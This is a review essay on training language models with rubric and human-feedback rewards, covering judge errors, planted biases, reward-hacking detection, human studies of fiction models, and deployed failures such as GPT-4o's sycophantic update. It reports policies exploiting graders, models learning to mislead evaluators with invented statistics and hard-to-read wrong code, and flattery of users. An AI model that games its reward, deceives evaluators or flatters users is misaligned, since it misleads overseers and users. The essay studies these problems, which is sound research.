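### Gains on medical questions

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI tested the idea in *Rubrics as Rewards* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini used the rubrics to score the Qwen model's answers. One question gave a patient's weight and blood readings and asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. An essential criterion in its rubric was that the answer recommend about 150 milliequivalents.

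Gunjal and colleagues tested the policy on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They also trained a comparison policy on GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings from 1 to 10, with no rubric. They first reported that rubrics raised the score by up to 28% relative to direct ratings, and by up to 31% in the revised paper. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and no physician read them, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes during training could have gained from the same mistakes in the test.

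A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
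| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric written without one gave about two-thirds of the full gain. The model-written rubrics did as well as the human-written ones when the model had an expert's answer to work from. This is encouraging for medicine, but a story prompt has no reference answer to turn into criteria.

In the most successful version, the judge read all the criteria and then gave one overall rating. This worked better than adding up the weights, but it loses some of the appeal of rubrics because it is harder to see where the rating came from. Removing the criteria that described likely mistakes left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a language model is bad at writing these criteria because it has to foresee how another model will go wrong.

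### Credit that the answer hasn't earned

GPT-4o-mini was easy to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues, including Gunjal, studied judge errors using GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. Each judge supplied the rewards for training two 7-billion-parameter Qwen policies, one on medical questions and one on science questions. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the policies' answers, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed that it was. The panel and the training judge scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between their scores came from the judges.

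The researchers checked the panel by comparing its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria and is 100 for a perfect match. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which is similar to how well human experts match one another on such rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but gpt-oss-120b scored about 80 in both, as high as the panel's members. So when the panel rejects something that gpt-oss-120b accepted, it's unclear which of them an expert would agree with.

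The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge newly marked as met every 25 steps, and calculated what share of this new credit all three panel members rejected. The table also gives scores on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers with the physicians' criteria:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| New credit rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
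| New credit rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3%, at step 200 | 31.9%, at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

By the end of training against the weak judge, the medical policy was mostly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. After step 200, its HealthBench score lost about a fifth of its earlier gain, while its training reward kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way.

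Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 of these errors. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving two items when the criterion required three. In another 35%, the judge assumed something that the answer had left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In most of the rest, the judge accepted a related point in place of the exact one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should prevent some of these errors with either judge.

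### Biases planted on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which errors in an ordinary judge a policy will find. So in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the errors themselves. They added a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself or a favoured word. They tried four such biases on each of two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health, and used the score without the bonus as the reference.

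A 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the favoured feature already appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones early in training, and the policy took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it, so a 400-step test of the judge would have shown no sign of the problem.

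The measured damage also depended on the test. After training with the self-praise bonus on the instruction tasks, the policy scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without any bonus. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, it scored higher with the bonus (10.5) than without it (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores to the same habits that the bonus had encouraged.

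They then tested whether another model could find the start of the hacking from the training logs, without seeing the reference score or knowing about the bonus. An agent that could search the logs, compare early answers with late ones and run its own calculations detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the start was off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that looked at sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three runs. This is promising, but each run had only one planted bias, and several of the favoured features are easy to spot once they become common. Real judges have many weaknesses at once, some probably much subtler.

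### Hiding some of the criteria

A fixed rubric is easy to exploit because a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable by leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. Within a step, the same criteria apply to all answers to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. Testing uses the full rubric.

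GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to prompts outside the training set. Claude costs 20 times as much per token. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy, with Claude's scores as the reference. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is GPT-4o-mini's late score minus Claude's.

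| | Best reference score | Late reference score | Late gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 |
| Medicine, half hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| Science, half hidden | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Hiding criteria narrowed the gap mostly by slowing the later decline. In science, the reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Peak scores barely changed, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from hiding criteria. But finding that moment takes a better judge than the one supplying the rewards.

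The medical gains may be noise. Late in training, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 26.2% with half the criteria hidden and 23.2% with the full rubric. When Yang and colleagues repeated the run with half the criteria hidden, the policy averaged 23.1%. Most of their other results come from single runs. The science results are more convincing, because the gain was larger and hiding half the criteria also helped both smaller policies.

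Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a group raises that to 50%. Grouping did better than hiding criteria separately in every comparison the researchers tabulated, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the medical experiment, which they ran twice, and in the earlier pair of runs grouping did 1.1 points worse.

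None of this can close a rubric gap, because hiding criteria doesn't add missing ones. Yang's experiments don't measure such gaps, because Claude also graded with written criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection to fixes applied during training and instead repairs the rubric before training.

### What the criteria leave out

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare, without rubrics, answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to answers from the model it started as. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

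Their ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. Completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. Overall quality fell from 4.9 to 3.9. The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

The researchers found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or being correct throughout. This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead or waste the reader's time. A policy can gain points by adding material. The share of safety criteria it met, such as advising the user to see a doctor, rose from 26% to 60%, and a stock sentence at the end of every answer would satisfy many of these criteria. The researchers call this explanation plausible and leave the direct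 test, training on a rebalanced rubric, to later work.

Even in the comparison without rubrics, the judges followed written instructions. They had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The panel was therefore switching from one written standard to another. This is enough to show that the rubrics left out qualities many people would care about. It doesn't show that doctors or patients would prefer the starting model's answers, because none of them compared the two models.

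A better training judge also helped here. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Judge errors therefore seem to account for more than half of the decline under the weak judge in both fields. Rubric gaps probably explain most of the rest, although the strong judge also makes some errors. The size of the problem varies considerably with the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the medical policy trained with the strong judge lost only 0.24 points in the panel's ratings, and its answers grew much less.

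Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no labels or panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's rubric score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it.

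But this measurement can only show whether a policy is learning to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measurement kept improving through the last checkpoint, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the starting model's answers to that checkpoint's.

In medicine, a developer who notices that answers are too long can write a criterion about length. Fiction may be harder to cover with written criteria, since even a long list missed much of what Spangher and colleagues could predict about votes on stories.

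### Adding criteria as the policy changes

*Auto-Rubric* draws its criteria from comparisons before any training starts. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* instead adds new ones throughout training, because a rubric written in advance can't cover habits that the policy hasn't yet developed. At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers to a prompt.
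2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that matter but that no existing criterion covers. Its instructions also ask it to watch for reward hacking.
3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores the policy's answers on the original criteria and the new ones together.

For example, a question about testing for carbon dioxide might have one criterion, that the answer mентions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility would get full marks, and so would one that usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion for each difference. One criterion the method found in practice was against "over-specification and over-enumeration", which is close to what the medical rubrics lacked.

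A short proof supports the idea. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric, so adding one of them lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that the new criteria are among the true ones, and o3-mini may well generate some that no reader cares about.

The method's largest gain was on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 46.4% of comparisons after training on fixed human-written rubrics and 55.0% after training with added criteria. Scores on the human-written rubrics rose less, from 61.0% to 63.2% on everyday requests and from 39.2% to 41.5% on expert science questions. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test scored without a judge, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

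Longer answers explain much of the AlpacaEval result. On the benchmark's length-corrected win rate, the policy scored 28.2% before training, 28.0% after training on fixed rubrics, and 30.4% with the added criteria. With this correction, the fixed rubrics' 16-point gain disappeared, and the further gain from the added criteria shrank from 8.6 points to 2.4. A second version of the method, which always compared the policy with the original model, did slightly better at 31.5%.

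New criteria don't correct judge errors, because the same judge applies them, and each added criterion is another opportunity for error. They close a rubric gap only if the compared answers differ in the missing quality and o3-mini identifies it. If the policy and its earlier version are equally dull, comparing their answers won't produce a criterion about dullness. The new criteria can also be obviously wrong. In a published example about making a compound from glyoxal, one version's added criteria concern the protection of human neurons, though this could be a mistake in preparing the figure.

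Language models also graded all the open-ended results. Better evidence about taste comes from experiments in which developers trained fiction models on rubrics and had people judge the stories.

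## Training runs whose results people judged

A gold judge may share the grader's mistakes. The surest way to avoid this is to have people judge the trained policy's work, but that takes a lot of reading. At Lambert's prices, 1,500 judgments cost between $1,500 and $15,000. To find out when the work starts to get worse, a researcher has to pay for new judgments at every stage of training, so most studies have people judge only the finished policy's work.

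### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the earliest of these experiments, and still one of the most thorough. The team, at OpenAI, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, about two-thirds of which concerned relationships. Hired labellers compared 64,832 pairs of summaries, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. It then used reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, to train a policy on about a million of the policy's own summaries.

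People preferred the largest policy's summaries, from a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to the posters' own about 70% of the time. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of its comparisons, while a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43%. The reward model had learned to overrate long summaries, and the policies' longer summaries accounted for some of their success. After a correction for length, the largest policy still won about 65%.

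The policy also did well on news articles, which it had never trained on. People rated its summaries almost as highly as those of a same-sized model trained on news summaries, although the policy's were about half as long. The reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost exactly as often as they agreed with one another.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize against the reward model by training a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with different strengths of KL penalty. Light training improved the summaries, according to the labellers. With heavier training, the labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their choices. One policy in the series reached a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, while the two main policies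 stopped at 14 and 18. A divergence of 14 is still large, since it means that a typical summary was about a million times more probable under the policy than under the starting model, and picking the best of 512 summaries gives a divergence of only 5.2.

The final reward model also had labels that the earlier one lacked, including more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries by policies trained against the earlier version. Those summaries were the most likely to reveal that version's mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues didn't measure how much these labels helped, but they found that doubling the total number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

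### Fiction from a model that judges itself

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction without any human labels. The judge is a frozen copy of the same model from before training. This can work if the model is better at recognising a good story than at writing one. The method has five steps:

1. The policy writes eight stories for one of 200 prompts.
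2. The judge compares every pair of stories on a single criterion. At first, this is how well the story fits the prompt.
3. Each story's reward is its share of wins, the same rule that trained Scientific Thinker.
4. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add another criterion, such as plot coherence or emotional resonance, until there are 13. Originality comes last.
5. The newest criterion counts for half of the reward, and the older ones share the other half equally.

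The researchers chose the interval of 100 steps after a test in which they trained policies on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding a criterion at that point gives the policy a new target before it overfits to the old one.

A short proof shows when self-judging can succeed. Suppose the policy writes two stories and the judge picks one. The expected gain in quality over a single story is

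gain = D · (q − ½)

where D is the average difference in quality between two stories, and q is the judge's chance of picking the better one, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If stories differ by 0.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 65% of the time, the gain is 0.03. A small training step on the judge's verdicts improves average quality in proportion to this gain. Progress therefore stops if the policy's stories become equally good or the judge can't tell them apart, and the stories get worse if the judge prefers the worse ones.

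In the human test, three professionals with creative writing experience each read the same 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, unlabeled and in random order. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. The trained model won 66.5% of the time on creativity and 61.5% on coherence, where its lead was smallest.

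This is good evidence that readers liked the stories better, but an untrained 4-billion-parameter model is a weak baseline. Motwani and colleagues also compared the trained model with larger ones, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. Training raised its win rate against an untrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters from 12.1% to 40.0%, and against one with 14 billion from 1.8% to 27.9%. The trained model still lost to an untrained model twice its size, so the readers may mostly have been rewarding basic competence that larger models already have.

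A published pair of stories fits that reading. The prompt asked for a story about a diplomatic envoy whose cloak draws stares on a distant colony. The trained model's story is more inventive, with glowing ink on the colonists' skin and flowers that change colour with the buyer's mood. But it leaves out the cloak, and a minister tells the envoy that she isn't from Earth, although Earth sent her and she has an Earth-dweller's skin. Both stories also rely on the same sort of aphorism. A character in the untrained model's story says, "Understanding is a luxury," and one in the trained model's story says, "Listening is a luxury here." I wouldn't call this a difference in taste, though one pair can't settle the question.

 

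The human test also can't show whether adding criteria gradually helped, because the annotators read no stories from the alternative versions. GPT-5.2 preferred a version that used all the criteria from the start to the untrained model in 69.6% of comparisons, close to the full method's 73.9%. Three random orders of the criteria did at least as well as the researchers' order.

### A grader trained on screenwriters' choices

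In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each based on an outline and character profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro then analysed each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its analyses of the roughly 1,400 pairs on which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the grader, to reproduce these analyses. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs on which several leading models agreed. However, an appendix describes the source of the preference data as machine annotations, so it is unclear how much the grader learned from the screenwriters' judgments.

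On 500 new pairs, the grader agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. A scalar reward model of the same size reached 54.1%, barely above guessing. In LitBench, which has about ten times as many human-labelled pairs, reward models did as well as the best trained judges. A grader that can already assess stories before training may have its biggest advantage when there are few labels.

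The policy was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with additional pretraining on fiction. It first learned to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then trained on the grader's verdicts. For each prompt, the grader compared the policy's stories with one of their number, picked at random, and gave +1 to those it preferred and −1 to the rest. People then compared stories for 300 new prompts:

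| The trained policy compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A policy trained on the scalar reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Gemini is much harder to beat than an untrained 4-billion-parameter model. But nobody compared Gemini with the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so some of the lead over Gemini could come from the extra pretraining and the novels.

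Li and colleagues also used the same training method with the scalar reward model, which isolates the grader's effect better. People preferred the policy trained on the reasoning judge 62.7% of the time. Here the grader with higher static agreement produced the better policy, unlike in some of the gold-judge experiments. Accuracy may not be the only reason, though, because the reasoning judge reasons about pairs of stories, while the scalar model gives each story a number.

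Li and colleagues don't say who the human judges were, how many took part, or whether they knew which model had written which story. If the judges were screenwriters like those who labelled the training pairs, the result shows that a model can learn one profession's taste from a grader. The result would apply more broadly if they were ordinary readers.

### Smaller gains and a near-tie

Other human tests were less favourable. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained writing models with rewards from either a judge that compares pairs or a scalar reward model. In one automatic test, a policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 1.01 points higher than one trained with the scalar model. When people compared another such pair of policies, they rated the pairwise-trained one better 28 times, worse 18 times and about the same 120 times. A lead of 10 in 166 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

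*RLMR* (2025) found that a policy trained only on a learned writing reward model did worse than policies whose reward also included a check on the prompt's explicit constraints. People rated 200 writing samples, and the policy trained only on the reward model scored lower on both content quality and following instructions.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, machine-learning researchers preferred the trained model's research plans to the untrained model's in 70.0% of their annotations (±5.3 points). They found that the trained model's plans often included more rigorous evaluations, while the untrained model's were simpler but often vague. Yet the average score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. A fairly small but consistent improvement can produce a 70% win rate, and the same may be true of the 70.5% for fiction. The researchers judged only the written plans, and a plan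 that looks rigorous can still fail when someone carries it out.

### When people approve wrong answers

Human approval can rise without the work getting better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on tasks with answer keys, so they could check the evaluators as well as the models. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it.

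The researchers trained the models with rewards that stood in for human approval. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on people's evaluations of this kind of argument or a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded the models for passing the two easiest tests, because the evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
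|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators' overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

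Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and described serious problems with it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still earn a higher reward by making its answers more convincing.

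Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human study. Text was also cut short in the programming task, though less severely, affecting about 30% of the problem descriptions. They doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

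Wen and colleagues defend the set-up in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that shortened inputs are common in training software and that real evaluators also lack the time to check an answer against a long document.

I think the criticism succeeds against the claim that standard training has this effect by default. But it doesn't overturn the human result, because people did approve many more wrong answers after the models had trained on rewards that didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers trained models on the true answers instead, correctness improved and people were misled far less often.

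Many graders in soft domains are in much the same position as that faulty reward model. Scientific Judge evaluates an abstract with no information about whether anyone ran the experiment, and a judge of advice has none about what happened to the person who took it. In both cases, the policy gets the same reward for a false statement as for a true one that sounds equally good. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they had an answer key. Without one, they would have seen only the rise in approval and would reasonably have called it progress.

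The risk is probably smaller for fiction, where a reader's enjoyment is a large part of quality. But readers who compare stories quickly can still prefer one they would think less of on a second reading.

Careful labelling reduces the problem. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in an earlier project liked summaries the researchers considered fairly poor. For their own project, they trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, and had labellers write down what they understood from each summary before reading the post. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This took thousands of hours of labelling and depended on researchers who could recognise a good summary themselves. It would be harder to find researchers who could do the same for poetry or medical advice.

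### How far the policies had moved

The runs that people judged most favourably differ greatly in how much they optimised:

| Run | Length of training | KL divergence from the starting model | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | About 1 million summaries | 14 and 18 | Trained labellers |
| Motwani and colleagues | 1,300 steps | Not reported | Three professionals |
| Li and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Annotators of unknown background |

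The 1,300 steps on fiction were probably a milder test than the step count suggests. Liu and colleagues' policies needed fewer steps to find the trick that fooled their gold judge, but Motwani and colleagues list a batch size of eight, so their whole run probably covered only about 10,400 stories, around a hundredth of the number of summaries in the OpenAI experiment. GPT-5.2's preference for the policy was also still rising late in the run, so the annotators judged it before any decline.

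The summary run is the only one of these in which people kept judging the policy's outputs after their quality had peaked. The fiction results support the claim that a grader built from few or no human labels can produce a moderate improvement that readers notice. They don't show how much further a developer could train before readers would start to object.

Readers compared two stories at a time, so they also couldn't report a loss of variety. Motwani and colleagues measured variety using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Their policy kept 93% of its initial entropy, while a policy trained on a fixed rubric kept 73%. Repeated phrases also became less common with their method and more common with the fixed rubric.

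But a model can vary its wording and still tell the same story every time, or start nearly every story with the same line, as one of Raychev and colleagues' policies did. Motwani's three annotators each read 500 stories by the trained model and would probably have noticed this, but their task was only to pick the better story in each pair. The students in *CreativeInstruct* did judge variety directly.

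## What deployed products have shown

Most of the training runs whose outputs people judged involved small policies and few readers. A company that trains a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people optimises much harder, and if its graders have a weakness, somebody will probably run into it in ordinary conversation.

But it's hard to tell from a product what caused a failure, because a company usually changes several things in one update, and outsiders never see the same model trained without one of them. The company also chooses what to disclose, and it mostly explains failures that users have already noticed. These cases can therefore show that a kind of failure happens at full scale, but not how often.

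### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first account, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

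OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explains that several reward signals rate each answer during training on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users.

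OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and three changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.4. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

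The tests before launch didn't catch the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy specifically. Scores on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had just added to the reward. A policy that had learned to earn approval by flattery would therefore do well in the trial, much as a policy can score well with a gold judge that shares the proxy's mistakes.

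OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before release. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive numbers, launched the update, and later called that the wrong decision. A few careful judgments were a better guide here than a much larger amount of user data. That is encouraging for anyone with a small labelling budget, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

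The accounts establish what OpenAI changed, what its tests showed and why it launched anyway, but the cause is much less clear. The rollback undid every change at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the model without the user ratings would have tested their effect directly, but OpenAI reports no such run. It also hasn't published how it weighted the signals or measured how sycophantic the model became.

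The two accounts also describe the ratings a little differently. In the first, they are a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and the problem was too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, they are an additional reward signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time OpenAI had rewarded a model for thumbs ratings, and that using them at all was risky. Both accounts could be accurate if earlier models had learned from ratings in some other way.

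Users usually rate advice before acting on it, so they can approve wrong answers that sound convincing, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did.

OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first account, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that.

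### A reward for goblins

OpenAI traced a less serious problem more precisely. Its models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. One such metaphor does no harm, and no test score fell. The habit was noticeable as a fault only across many answers, like the opening line that Raychev and colleagues' policy used in nearly every story.

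OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the other answers. When OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

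OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as creature words became more common in those answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself, because some of the models' answers became examples for later training. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

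OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool against mentioning them. A developer who removes a faulty reward may therefore also have to filter out of the training data what earlier models wrote under it.

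This is better evidence than the GPT-4o accounts, because the researchers compared answers to the same task and tracked the habit during training. But they don't report a run without the reward. They also don't say whether the reward came from a model trained on people's choices or from a prompted judge, so the case doesn't show which kind of grader had the weakness.

### Choosing models by popular vote

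A company can optimise for human votes without training on them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote between pairs of anonymous models, and the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If a company enters many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, it is doing best-of-n sampling over whole models, with the voters as the grader.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

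The top version in such a contest is probably both lucky and popular. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the limited number of votes adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 45 points above the average. About 9 of those points are luck and will disappear as more people vote. The other 36 will remain because voters prefer that version, whether for good reasons or bad ones.

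Singh and colleagues also entered models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. Their simulations are less helpful because the reported benefits are inconsistent. In one place the paper gives a benefit of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another it gives about 50 points from testing 20.

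Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated benefit depends on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 private tests would raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would then shrink the gain towards zero. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, that any developer may test privately, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Even so, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

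Arena is probably right that the luck fades. It also claims that any substantial lasting gain must come from a better model, but that follows only if voters prefer models for the right reasons. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought an earlier response from Arena had skipped the main issue, which was that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

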